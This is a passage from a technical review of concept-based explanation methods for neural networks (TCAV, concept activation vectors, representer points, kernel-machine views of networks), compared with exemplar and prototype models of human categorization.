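An outlier's effect on the mean also has no upper limit. If the outlier were at (2, 100), the mean would be (2, 2), which points 45 degrees away from the other 49 examples. In a Gaussian sum, no example can contribute more than 1. The concept density that CARs use for saliency maps averages the similarities instead of summing them, so removing an example makes each remaining one count a little more and changes the density everywhere. But the change is the average similarity minus $k(x_i, x)$, divided by $n - 1$, so with 50 examples it can't exceed 1/49, or about 0.02.

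For TCAV, the shift matters only if it changes the sign of a directional derivative. If the comparison examples have their mean at the origin and the CAV is the difference of means, removing the original outlier at (2, 10) turns the CAV by 5.7 degrees. If the gradients for zebra photographs pointed in random directions, about 3 percent of the derivatives would change sign, and the TCAV score would hardly move. But in the last hidden layer of a typical classifier, every photograph has the same gradient. If that gradient is (−1, 20), the derivative is positive with the outlier and negative without it, so removing one picture out of 50 changes the TCAV score from 1 to 0.

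The formula for the mean also applies to *steering vectors* computed as a difference of means. Engineers add steering vectors to a language model's activations to change its behaviour.

A local kernel limits the change in summed similarity, but not always the change in the final classification. The GCM uses only the ratio of the summed similarities, so a single exemplar can determine how the model classifies items far from all the exemplars. Suppose 49 A items lie at 0 on one axis, 50 B items at 5, and one stray A item at 10. With an exponential kernel and $c = 1$, the GCM puts an item at 20 in A with a probability of 0.75. Without the stray item, the probability is 0.007. Both probabilities are the same for an item at 200 or 2,000.

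### Refitting the weights

If a method learns how much each example counts, removing one example can change the weights of all the others. In the earlier support vector example, with striped pictures at 0 and 1 and a comparison picture at 3, the classifier with the kernel $e^{-d^2}$ put a picture at 50 inside the "striped" region because $\beta$ was 0.19. If the user removes the striped picture at 0 and refits the classifier, the weight on the picture at 1 rises from 0.62 to 1.02, and $\beta$ falls to zero. The picture at 50 is then outside the region, even though the removed example was 50 units away.

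With the broader kernel $e^{-d^2/16}$, however, the picture at 0 had a weight of zero, so removing it changes nothing, even for new pictures right beside it. One example can therefore have no influence on a support vector classifier or affect it across the whole space.

Penalized logistic regression weights each example in proportion to the classifier's error on it, so unusual examples tend to have more influence than they would in an average. Owen's theorem implies that this difference disappears when there are very many comparison pictures, because then only the mean of the concept examples matters.

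### Set size and coherence in people

Psychologists can also change the examples people learn from. *Training Set Coherence and Set Size Effects on Concept Generalization and Recognition* (2020) describes an experiment with six training conditions that differed in *set size*, the number of examples per category, and *coherence*, how similar the examples were to the category average. People who saw coherent sets learned faster and classified new items better. Set size had little effect, and recognition of individual examples did not differ reliably between conditions.

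A prototype model can explain these results. If examples vary around a category's true centre with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a prototype formed by averaging $n$ examples typically misses the centre by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ on each dimension. Halving $\sigma$ therefore reduces the error as much as quadrupling $n$.

An exemplar model can also explain the effects on learning and generalization, so they don't favour either model. In a coherent set, a new item near the centre has many close neighbours from its own category. Doubling the number of examples in every category roughly doubles all the summed similarities, which leaves their ratios about the same.

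Fitting both models to people's responses gave more specific evidence. Prototype strategies became more common as coherence increased, which supports the view that the examples affect what people store. This evidence is limited, though, because someone who remembers every example of a coherent category can respond almost exactly like someone who remembers only its average. When the members are very close together, an item's summed similarity to them is nearly the number of members times its similarity to their mean.

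Early experiments with dot patterns suggested that varied examples help people generalize. This benefit did not appear in later experiments that gave every group the same number of training trials. Training on less varied examples has even improved the classification of new items far from the category's centre. A simple exemplar account has difficulty explaining this result, because a more varied training set is more likely to contain examples close to those items.

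### Categories that differ in variability

Stewart and Chater (2002), in *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization*, tested how people classify an item that lies between a tight category and a scattered one. Sixty-four students learned two categories of circles that differed only in the position of a dot on the circumference. Each category had eight examples, with a standard deviation of 11 degrees in one and 28 degrees in the other. The critical item lay between the categories, 28 degrees from the nearest member of each.

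An exemplar model usually assigns this item to the tight category, because that category's other members are also fairly close. A *distributional model* predicts the opposite. It represents each category by a mean and a spread, and picks the category more likely to have produced the item. With eight examples drawn from each distribution, the critical item would typically be about 44 degrees from the tight category's mean and 68 degrees from the scattered category's. These distances are 4.0 and 2.4 standard deviations, so the scattered category is roughly 50 times more likely to have produced it.

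Some students saw the examples one at a time, and others saw them all together. Half of the students also got a hint that one category was more variable. The table gives the share of responses that put the critical item in the scattered category.

| | One at a time | All together |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Hint | 0.37 | 0.74 |

The results for examples shown one at a time favour the exemplar model over the distributional model, but not over a simple prototype model, because the critical item is also closer to the tight category's average. In the earlier watermelon and basketball example, the sphere was instead halfway between the two averages.

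The result with the hint and all the examples together favours the distributional model. Nosofsky and Johansen have argued that exemplar models can explain many such reversals because similarity depends on attention and sensitivity, which change with the context. That argument is hard to apply here because the circles vary in only one way, so attention can't shift between dimensions. Stewart and Chater also show that, for their arrangement, the GCM favours the tight category at any single value of $c$. To explain the result, it would need a different sensitivity for each category or a bias toward one response. They think people may instead choose between strategies.

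Their next experiment comes close to a mean-replacement test on people. Thirty-two students classified rectangles or ellipses that varied in height and width. The scattered category's standard deviation was twice the tight category's in one condition and about four times the tight category's in the other, while each category's mean stayed the same. Students put items between the two categories in the scattered category more often when the difference in spread was larger, which should not have happened if they used only the means.

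This is good evidence against a pure prototype model, though means that are equal in pixels may not be quite equal in people's psychological space. Both the exemplar and the distributional model predict the change, but they disagree about items at the same distance from the nearest examples in the two conditions. For these items, the exemplar model predicts fewer "scattered" responses when the difference in spread is larger, while the distributional model predicts more. According to Stewart and Chater, neither model could account for the whole pattern of changes.

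Variability may also affect how people perceive differences. Students who learned a diverse category of drawn flowers extended it farther beyond the studied examples than students who learned a more tightly clustered one. The GCM could explain this with a lower sensitivity to distance, $c$, for the students who learned the diverse category. Changing the examples people learn may therefore affect every judgment they make about the category, even if they store only exemplars, because it may change $c$ as well as the stored items.

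### The same concepts from two collections of pictures

Explainable AI has no equally controlled tests of coherence or spread, but researchers have swapped one whole collection of pictures for another. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) compared explanations based on ADE20k and Pascal, two datasets of pictures whose contents people have labelled. For each of 32 concepts common enough in both, the researchers learned one CAV from each dataset, using logistic regression on the penultimate layer of a network trained to recognize scenes. The two CAVs for a concept were generally not very similar, although both predicted the concept well.

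This shows that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a CAV is stable. Two directions can each separate striped from plain pictures and still give different signs for the same gradient. However, the swap doesn't isolate the effect of the concept examples, because the pictures without the concept also came from the new dataset, and changing those alone can change a CAV.

The researchers also used *NetDissect*, a method that names individual neurons. It measures how much the area where a neuron is highly active overlaps with the area that people labelled as a concept, and names the neuron after the concept with the largest overlap. The overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. Of 123 neurons with an overlap above 0.04 in both datasets, 69 got very different names depending on the dataset. The table gives the overlaps for four of them.

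| Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal | Overlap with each in ADE20k | Overlap with each in Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool table | Airplane | 0.135, 0.000 | 0.002, 0.079 |
| Tent | Bus | 0.042, 0.000 | 0.005, 0.279 |
| Stove | Bottle | 0.064, 0.029 | 0.005, 0.163 |
| Flower | Food | 0.082, 0.033 | 0.064, 0.069 |

The names may differ because these neurons respond to several concepts and each dataset reveals a different one. The researchers tested this and found that only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of the concepts they were named after. That test may be too strict, because the datasets use different words for some concepts, such as "plane" in ADE20k and "airplane" in Pascal. Some of the zeros in the table could therefore reflect missing labels. The 69 also include neurons that changed from "car" to "bus", which many people would consider a small difference. But a change from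 "pool table" to "airplane" shows how much a neuron's name can depend on the pictures used to find it.

Pictures of the same concept can differ between the datasets. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The datasets also differ in how often a concept occurs. Dogs appeared in the explanation of "corn field" when the researchers used Pascal, but not when they used ADE20k.

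To estimate how well each dataset could represent the network, the researchers retrained the network's final layer on the dataset's pictures, using the original network's predictions as labels. The retrained layer reproduced only 75.7 percent of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7 percent with Pascal, even though it could use all the network's features. An explanation limited to the labelled concepts has less information, so a user could run this test before choosing where to collect examples.

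Researchers have also deliberately changed how important a concept appeared to be by altering its example pictures, without changing the network. This is possible because moving each of 50 activation vectors a small amount in the same direction moves their mean by the same amount. If only one picture were altered, its vector would have to move 50 times as far to have the same effect.

### Red triangles

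A set of examples can also contain a second concept that the user didn't intend. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls a CAV *entangled* if it also distinguishes pictures with and without another concept. The researchers studied this with Elements, a collection of artificial pictures in which they could control the colour, shape, texture and position of every object.

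In one experiment, networks were trained on three versions of a dataset of coloured shapes. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, all triangles were also red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar as the link between the two concepts grew stronger. In the third version, they were almost as similar to each other as two CAVs for the same concept.

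Suppose the CAV is a difference of means, and one unit responds to red and another to triangles. If the average activations are (1, 1) for red examples that are all triangles and (0.2, 0.3) for comparison pictures, the "red" CAV points along (0.8, 0.7). A class score that depends only on triangles, with the gradient (0, 1), then has a positive derivative along the "red" CAV. Adding red circles to the concept examples will help if the network represents the two features separately, but adding more red triangles won't.

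Nicolson and colleagues found this pattern in TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". When colours and shapes were independent, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" also had a high score. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures containing striped triangles, so they concluded that it was unlikely to be using redness and that the score for "red" was misleading.

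The accuracy shows that the network didn't need redness, but redness may still have had an effect. Red was a reliable sign of a triangle in that version, so the network could have raised the class score slightly for red objects without making any errors. A better test would be to change a triangle from blue to red and see whether the score rises. Similar changes would be harder to make for concepts in photographs, where changing one feature often changes others.

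A CAV can also be entangled with the absence of other concepts. Each object in Elements has only one colour, and the CAVs for different colours often pointed in partly opposite directions. A "red" CAV therefore also represents "not blue" and "not green". If red raises a class score, a reader can't tell whether the network responded to redness or to the absence of blue.

### Stripes on the left

The position of the concept in the examples matters too. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, produces a list of activations for each position in a grid laid over the picture. If the grid has 7 by 7 positions with 512 activations each, the activation vector has 25,088 numbers. If all the stripes in the examples are on the left, the striped and comparison pictures have about the same average activations at positions on the right, so the difference of means is close to zero there.

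Nicolson and colleagues show this by calculating the CAV's length separately at each position. They call these lengths its *spatial norms*. When they used examples with red objects only on the left, the CAV was long on the left and short on the right. When the objects could be anywhere, the norms averaged over repeated training runs were roughly even, although individual CAVs could still favour some positions. They found similar effects with photographs after greying out the edges or the middle of striped pictures.

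For the class "striped triangles on the left", a CAV from examples with stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, but one from examples with stripes on the right often scored no differently from a random vector. Someone who collected only the second kind of example might wrongly conclude that the network ignored stripes. Collecting both kinds can show whether the network responds differently to the same concept in different places.

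A CAR whose kernel uses ordinary distance would still have this problem. Stripes on the left and stripes on the right produce different activation vectors in the same layer, so a region learned from one kind of picture may not include the other. With a CAR, though, adding examples with stripes on the right can create a second cluster without weakening the first, whereas a mean would average the two together.

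### Advice on choosing examples

The most specific advice on the number of pictures comes from *FastCAV*, which recommends at least 60 examples per concept. The paper varied the number of concept and random pictures together in three image networks and measured how accurately the CAVs separated the two kinds. Accuracy remained high with more than 60 of each. This supports 60 as a rough minimum for detecting common visual concepts with a difference of means, but not for getting a stable direction or TCAV score. The experiment didn't test whether another 60 pictures of the same concept would give a similar CAV, and a separate stability test changed only the random pictures.

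In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) offer advice for choosing between several example sets. Their method, *RCAV*, moves each picture's activation vector a fixed distance along the CAV and measures how the network's output changes. The concept's score is the share of pictures for which the output doesn't fall, minus 0.5. To test whether a score is meaningful, they compare it with *null scores*, which they calculate from new vectors trained on data with shuffled concept labels.

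They recommend the set whose null scores have the lowest variance, because less variable null scores make a real effect easier to detect. Suppose a concept has a score of 0.3. If only 2 of 500 null scores are at least that far from zero, the $p$-value is 0.004, and the score is significant. If 100 of them are, the $p$-value is 0.2, and the user will conclude that the concept has no demonstrable effect.

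This reasoning is sound for false negatives, but Pfau and colleagues report no experiment that tests the rule. The rule also doesn't identify the set that best represents the concept. A collection of striped shirts could have less variable null scores than a mixture of shirts, tigers and awnings, and still be a worse definition of "striped". One advantage of the rule is that it uses only the null scores, so it doesn't directly reward a user for choosing the set that makes the concept look most important.

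Pfau and colleagues also recommend drawing the same number of examples from each of the network's classes. If most of the striped pictures are zebras and most of the comparison pictures are not, the CAV may partly represent zebras. Nicolson and colleagues suggest checking whether related concepts are as similar as expected and examining the spatial norms. These checks are more useful for finding unwanted concepts than a minimum number of examples, because they test what the CAV represents, not only how well it separates the pictures.

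### Noise, selection and disagreement

Different example sets can give different results because of *sampling noise*, the chance variation between sets collected in the same way. Another cause is *biased selection*, as when someone who wants striped things in general collects only shirts. Two people may also disagree about what "striped" means. Collecting more pictures reduces the noise, but not the bias or the disagreement.

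Suppose a layer has 512 units that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the true mean for striped pictures is a distance of 3 from a known comparison mean. The average of $n$ unbiased examples has a squared error of about $512/n$, so the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is about $3/\sqrt{9 + 512/n}$, where 1 means the directions are identical. Now suppose another user collects only shirts, whose mean also differs by 3 in an unrelated "fabric" direction.

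| Number of examples | Similarity to true direction, unbiased | Similarity to true direction, shirts only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

As examples are added, the direction learned from the unbiased set approaches the true direction, while the one learned from the shirts approaches a direction 45 degrees away from it. With unlimited examples and a boundary halfway between the means, the unbiased classifier is right about 93 percent of the time. The shirt classifier is right about 98 percent of the time on shirts and comparison pictures, because it can use both stripes and fabric. A user who looked only at accuracy might therefore prefer the shirts, but the shirt classifier recognizes only half of the striped pictures without fabric.

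Randomly splitting one collection in half and fitting a CAV to each half estimates the noise, but it can't reveal the bias, because both halves contain only shirts. Detecting the bias requires sets from different sources, such as shirts, animals and buildings. If these sets give similar TCAV scores, the result probably doesn't depend on fabric or fur. If the scores are very different, averaging them would hide that the network treats striped shirts and striped animals differently.

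When two people disagree about a concept, their example sets need a different check, because it may be that neither set contains a mistake. For example, one person may count tartan as striped while the other does not. Pfau and colleagues mention a similar choice for colours, which a user can define with plain patches or with coloured objects. Asking both people to sort the same pictures would show where their concepts differ. If they combine their examples, a mean gives one compromise direction, while a kernel sum keeps the tartan as a separate cluster that one of them would not call striped. Reporting a separate result for each definition lets readers see whether the disagreement affects the conclusion about the network.

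## What happens when the random comparison examples are changed

Two runs of TCAV on the same 50 striped pictures can give different scores because each run compares them with a different batch of random pictures. A user might get a score of 0.7 from one batch, which suggests that stripes raise the zebra score, and 0.5 from another, which suggests no consistent effect. Larger batches reduce some of this variation, but using a different kind of comparison picture changes what the score measures.

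### The comparison examples as a contrast category

Comparison examples have the same role as category B in the context model. In the 5-4 structure, the model predicts more errors on 1110 than on 1010 mainly because 1110 has close neighbours in B. A CAV also depends on both the concept examples and the comparison examples. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) treats the CAV as a random vector whose distribution follows from the activations of the concept and comparison pictures. When the CAV is computed as a difference of means, its expected value is $\mu_C - \mu_0$, where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_0$ are the true mean activations of the concept and comparison pictures.

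Suppose one unit responds to stripes and another to any repeating texture. Striped pictures have average activations of (3, 4), random photographs (1, 1) and dotted textures (1, 4). Before scaling, the CAV is (2, 3) for striped pictures versus random photographs and (2, 0) for striped pictures versus dotted textures. If the zebra score has the gradient (1, −1), the directional derivative is negative along the first vector and positive along the second. Both results are correct, because random photographs differ from striped pictures in texture as well as stripes, while dotted pictures differ only in stripes. Collecting more pictures makes each vector more precise but doesn't remove the difference between them.

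Schnoor and colleagues warn that the choice of comparison pictures is rather arbitrary and that earlier work largely overlooked how strongly CAVs can depend on it. They illustrate the danger with an attack that manipulates a CAV so that the directional derivatives for selected classes shift toward chosen signs. The attack is a worst case and works directly on activations, so it doesn't show how much TCAV scores differ between ordinary collections of photographs.

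### How fast the vector settles

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, by Julia Wenkmann and Damien Garreau, studies the noise that remains once the user has chosen a kind of comparison picture. The $n$ concept examples stay fixed, and the user draws $N$ comparison examples at random from a distribution $F_0$. Logistic regression with a squared penalty then produces the vector $\beta_N$. Their theorem says that as $N$ grows,

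$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

The vector's fluctuations around a fixed limit $\beta_\infty$ become approximately normal, with covariance $\Sigma/N$. Wenkmann and Garreau measure variability by adding the variances of the vector's coordinates. Under a further technical condition, this total falls in proportion to $1/N$. Using ten times as many comparison pictures therefore cuts the variance to a tenth, but reduces the typical error only by a factor of about 3.2.

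The theorem has four main assumptions. As in Owen's theorem, the comparison distribution must surround the concept mean, and its extreme values must be rare. The intercept must fall like $-\log N$, and $\beta_N$ must converge to a fixed vector. Because the theorem assumes convergence, it shows only how fast $\beta_N$ converges. The penalty makes convergence plausible because it keeps the weights finite even if the comparison distribution doesn't surround the concept mean.

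The proof also gives an equation for the limit:

$$\beta_\infty = \frac{n}{\lambda}\,(\bar{x} - \tilde{z})$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the concept examples, and $\tilde{z}$ is the average of the comparison distribution with weights proportional to $e^{\beta_\infty \cdot z}$. Only the mean and number of the concept examples affect the limit. If the comparison distribution is normal with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, the equation becomes

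$$\beta_\infty = \Big(\Sigma_0 + \frac{\lambda}{n} I\Big)^{-1}(\bar{x} - \mu_0)$$

A very weak penalty gives Owen's limit, and a very strong one gives the direction of the difference of means.

The penalty also affects how many comparison examples the user needs. In the earlier one-variable case, the user needed about 8 million without a penalty, but needs only about 3,100 for the same relative precision if $\lambda = n$.

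### Other classifiers

The $1/N$ rule is exact at every sample size for a difference of means, because the total variance of that difference is the comparison pictures' total variance divided by $N$.

Wenkmann and Garreau also prove a bound for the kernel classifier that defines a CAR. With a Gaussian kernel, replacing one comparison example moves the classifier's weight vector in feature space by at most $2/(\lambda N)$. A standard inequality then limits the variance to half the sum of the squared changes from replacing each example in turn:

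$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot N \cdot \Big(\frac{2}{\lambda N}\Big)^2 = \frac{2}{\lambda^2 N}$$

The bound applies to a version of the classifier that gives the two groups equal total weight and omits the constant term. That term determines how the classifier treats pictures far from every example, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the whole region is stable.

Their theorem for the *hinge loss*, which linear support vector machines use, is less informative. It averages the loss over all the pictures, so the fixed concept examples count for less as $N$ grows. In the limit they have no influence, and the best vector is zero. Experiments are therefore better evidence about hinge-loss CAVs.

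### The experiments

Wenkmann and Garreau varied $N$ from 10 to 300. At each value they computed 50 CAVs from separately drawn comparison sets, measured how much the vectors varied, and repeated the procedure ten times. They used four kinds of data:

- **Images:** ResNet-50 and other image networks, with concepts such as "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted".
- **Tables:** small networks that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, with "male" and "female" as concepts.
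- **Text:** a BERT classifier of film reviews and the language model SmolLM2, with positive, negative and neutral adjectives.
- **Images with text:** CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, with the same visual concepts as the image networks.

They concluded that variance fell roughly as $1/N$ for every kind of data and every estimator. But the curves they fitted differ greatly. Each has the form $a/N + b$, where $b$ is the variance that would remain with unlimited comparison pictures. The table gives the values for one layer of ResNet-50 and the reduction in variance between $N = 10$ and $N = 300$. If the variance fell exactly as $1/N$, the reduction would be 30-fold.

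| Estimator | Fitted variance | Reduction from 10 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 21-fold |
| Kernel classifier (CAR) | 3.30/N + 0.023 | 11-fold |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 7-fold |
| Hinge loss | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 1.6-fold |

Using 30 times as many pictures reduced the variance by only about a third for the hinge loss. Randomness in fitting the classifier may explain part of the remaining variance. In the tabular experiments, changing the starting point of the fit made little difference, but the layer, the scaling of the activations and the penalty strength all affected the variability. A sample size adequate for one network may therefore be too small for another.

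### Why a stable vector can give an unstable score

A directional derivative is a dot product with the CAV, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. The TCAV score uses only the derivative's sign, which can keep changing if the derivative is close to zero.

With the limiting vector, the derivative might be clearly positive for six of ten zebra photographs, clearly negative for two and exactly zero for two. When $N$ is large, the six positive photographs always count toward the score, the two negative ones never do, and each of the two borderline ones counts in half of the runs. If the borderline photographs vary independently, the score is 0.6 in a quarter of the runs, 0.7 in half and 0.8 in a quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.07. If they have the same gradient, they change sign together, so the score is either 0.6 or 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Multiplying $N$ by 100 makes the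 derivatives fluctuate a tenth as much but changes none of these figures.

Few real photographs have a derivative of exactly zero. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, model the derivative for one input as normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability that it is positive is

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{N}\,\mu/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If $\mu$ is zero, the probability is 0.5 for every $N$. If $\mu$ is $0.03\sigma$, the derivative has the wrong sign in about 30 percent of runs at $N = 300$, but in only 0.1 percent at $N = 10{,}000$. An unstable score in an experiment that stops at 300 might therefore settle with more pictures.

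The evidence is mixed on how often scores stay unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau report that the variance of the scores stayed roughly constant in most settings, but their fitted curves include clear exceptions. In one BERT layer, the variance fell about 30-fold between $N = 10$ and $N = 300$ with difference-of-means vectors, but only 2.3-fold with logistic regression.

### Averaging over several runs

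TCAV users usually reduce this variation by averaging the scores from several runs, each with a separate comparison set. If the runs are independent and equally variable, averaging $s$ of them divides the variance by $s$. In the example with two independent borderline photographs, 25 runs reduce the standard deviation from 0.07 to 0.014. Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random pictures among different numbers of runs and found that the average score varied less with more runs.

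They therefore recommend the difference of means, with as many comparison pictures as is practical, to users who need a stable vector, for example to steer a model. For users who need a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the pictures among several runs of modest size and averaging the results.

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice about scores. If the total number of pictures is fixed, more runs mean fewer pictures in each, so each vector is noisier. For an input with a weak but real effect, this pulls the average toward 0.5. Suppose $\mu = 0.1\sigma$ and there are 1,000 pictures. A single run with all of them gives a positive derivative with a probability of 0.999. If they are split into ten runs of 100, each run does so with a probability of only 0.84.

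### Smoothing the score

Schnoor and colleagues propose to use the whole budget for one vector and replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one. For $m$ photographs, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\big(\kappa\,S(x_i)/\tau_i\big)$$

where $S(x_i)$ is the directional derivative for photograph $i$ and $\tau_i$ is its standard deviation across possible CAVs. A derivative far from zero, relative to its noise, gives a vote near 0 or 1, and one close to zero gives a vote near 0.5. The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharp the votes are, and a very large value recovers the ordinary TCAV score.

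They suggest two values for $\kappa$. Setting $\kappa = 1$ makes each vote the probability that the true derivative is positive, given the observed derivative and no prior opinion about the true one. Setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ gives the same expected vote as averaging $s$ runs, with a variance that is never larger.

For a difference of means, $\tau_i$ is easy to estimate. The user takes the dot product of each example's activation vector with the photograph's gradient and computes the variance of these products within each group. The user then divides each variance by the group's size, adds the two results and takes the square root.

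The table applies the normal model to a budget of 1,000 pictures. The weak input has $\mu = 0.1\sigma$. The neutral input has $\mu = 0$, so its average vote is 0.5 with every method.

| Method | Weak input, average vote | Weak input, standard deviation | Neutral input, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, yes-or-no votes | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Ten runs of 100, averaged | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
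| Smoothed to match ten runs | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Smoothed with κ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Averaging helps a lot with the neutral input, but it makes the weak input's vote less accurate and more variable. Matched smoothing does better than averaging on both inputs. Smoothing with $\kappa = 1$ preserves the weak effect but doesn't fully solve the original problem, because a neutral input's vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however large $N$ is.

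Schnoor and colleagues tested these methods on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten classes and 250 redrawn CAVs for each setting. The ordinary TCAV score consistently varied the most, and the smoothed score that matched averaged runs varied the least. Variance fell as sample size grew for every method, though generally more slowly than $1/N$. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so its main benefit is a better account of how certain each score is.

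### A stable vector for the wrong concept

The $1/N$ theorem holds the concept examples fixed, so it leaves out the noise from choosing them. If both groups are random samples, the covariance of a difference of means is

$$\frac{\Sigma_C}{n} + \frac{\Sigma_0}{N}$$

where $\Sigma_C$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the covariances of the concept and comparison pictures' activations. With 50 of each and equal covariances, even unlimited comparison pictures only halve the total variance. Redrawing the comparison pictures, however many times, tests only the second term.

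Adding more comparison pictures cannot correct a biased example set, such as one in which every red object is a triangle. TCAV's t-test does not guard against this bias, because a misleading score easily passes the test if it is the same in every run.

In the experiment with bird photographs, Schnoor and colleagues compared the scores with two reference directions for each attribute. The first was the difference between all pictures with the attribute and all pictures without it, which can partly reflect the species that tend to have the attribute. The second averaged the differences within each species, which reduces this problem. The two references sometimes gave considerably different results for the same class. With larger samples, some smoothed scores had slightly larger errors relative to the second reference, even though their variance had fallen.

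## Whether a sum over examples makes a method an exemplar model

A weighted sum over examples can't show which trained models are exemplar models, because the formula fits nearly all of them. A penalized linear classifier computes the same kind of sum as an exemplar model, although it keeps no examples, and theorems about deep networks extend this result much further.

### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, wrote a network's class scores as sums over its training pictures. Let $f_i$ be the activation vector of training picture $i$ in the last hidden layer, and $f_t$ that of a new picture. The score for a class is then

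$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,(f_i \cdot f_t), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i}$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on picture $i$ and $s_i$ is that picture's score for the class. The theorem requires that training include a squared penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the last layer's weights and that it have reached a point where the gradient is zero. The earlier layers can have almost any form, because the last layer is a linear classifier on the features they supply.

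Each term in the sum is a *representer value*. Training pictures with positive values raise the score, and those with negative values lower it. In one example, a network labelled an antelope as a deer. Many of the training pictures that lowered the antelope score most showed an antelope beside another animal but were labelled as the other animal.

Many existing networks don't meet the two conditions. For these, Yeh and colleagues fit a new, penalized last layer that imitates the original network's outputs. This took less than a minute for the image network VGG-16, and the outputs computed from the sum had a correlation of almost 1 with the actual ones.

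The values can also help find mislabeled training examples. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels in a set of car and horse pictures, then simulated a user who checked the pictures with the largest coefficients first. This method found as many wrong labels as *influence functions*, which estimate how much each training example affects the loss, and correcting them gave a more accurate classifier.

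*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out a limitation of representer values, which depend only on the final layer's representation, whereas influence functions use the whole model. The sum does not account for how the training pictures also shaped the features.

### Networks as kernel machines

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, made a claim about the whole network. A *kernel machine* is a model that computes a weighted sum of similarities to training examples. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on those examples. An adjustment made for one picture also changes the output for others, and the size of this side effect depends on how well the two pictures' gradients line up. (A picture's gradient lists how fast its output changes with each weight.)

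Adding up these effects over the whole of training gives the *path kernel*:

$$K(x, x_i) = \int \nabla_w y(x) \cdot \nabla_w y(x_i)\,dt$$

The trained network's output is

$$y(x) = \sum_i a_i\,K(x, x_i) + b$$

where $b$ is the output before training. The weight $a_i$ reflects the network's error on example $i$, averaged over training. Domingos concludes that deep networks effectively memorize their training data and that their weights are a "superposition of the training examples".

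The result is exact only when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, approaches zero. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) extended it to ordinary training, with an error term proportional to the sum of the squared learning rates. For 10,000 steps at a rate of 0.001, that sum is 0.01. At a rate of 0.1 it is 100, and the theorem may give no useful approximation. Their proof also assumes a smoothness that the common ReLU activation function, $\max(0, x)$, lacks.

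A more basic objection is that the weights $a_i$ depend on the new item, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine each example has one fixed weight. Suppose the network's error on a training picture is 1 in the first half of training and 0.1 in the second. The training picture's weight is then 1 for a new picture whose gradient lines up with its own only in the first half, and 0.1 for a new picture whose gradient does so only in the second. Domingos acknowledges this dependence and argues that the weights still play much the same role as in other kernel machines. Courtois and colleagues find the weights difficult to interpret, and point out that it is the rate at which the network's output changes during training that is exactly a kernel machine.

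However, they don't dismiss the theorem. In simple tasks, they found that the kernel helped them understand a network's predictions. In a harder task, where a network had to recover a shape from its boundary, they found limits to both the network's ability to interpolate and the kernel's usefulness for interpretation.

### What the formula fails to distinguish

A network output that can be written as a sum over training examples can sometimes also be written as a sum over other examples. Suppose a layer has two units and the zebra score uses the weights (2, 1). Training pictures with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), with coefficients of 2 and 1, add up to those weights. Pictures the network never saw, with activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) and coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5, add up to the same weights. In a layer with 512 units, the zebra score can be written exactly as a weighted sum of dot products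 with the activation vectors of any 512 pictures, provided those vectors are linearly independent, even if the pictures were taken after training ended.

Yeh and colleagues' coefficients are more informative than this, because they come from the training losses and help to explain how the network got its weights. But they don't show that the network looks up any training picture when it classifies a new one.

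The path kernel formula is even less restrictive if its weights can vary freely with the new item. Any function $f$ can then be written in this form wherever $K(x, x_1)$ isn't zero, by setting $a_1(x) = (f(x) - b)/K(x, x_1)$ and every other weight to zero. Domingos's theorem is therefore informative only because it specifies the kernel and weights that training produces.

The psychological experiments show why a sum over examples isn't enough to make a method an exemplar model. In 1992, Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley used a feature-link network to represent the prototype view. That network also learns by gradient descent, so with small enough steps it is approximately a kernel machine. Yet it fitted people's responses far worse than the context model, which is an exemplar model. If every kernel machine were an exemplar model, the experiment would have compared two exemplar models.

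Domingos also cites evidence that deep networks often appear to replay whole training instances. This is better evidence of storage than the theorem, because a network trained by gradient descent might not have replayed them.

### What else an exemplar model needs

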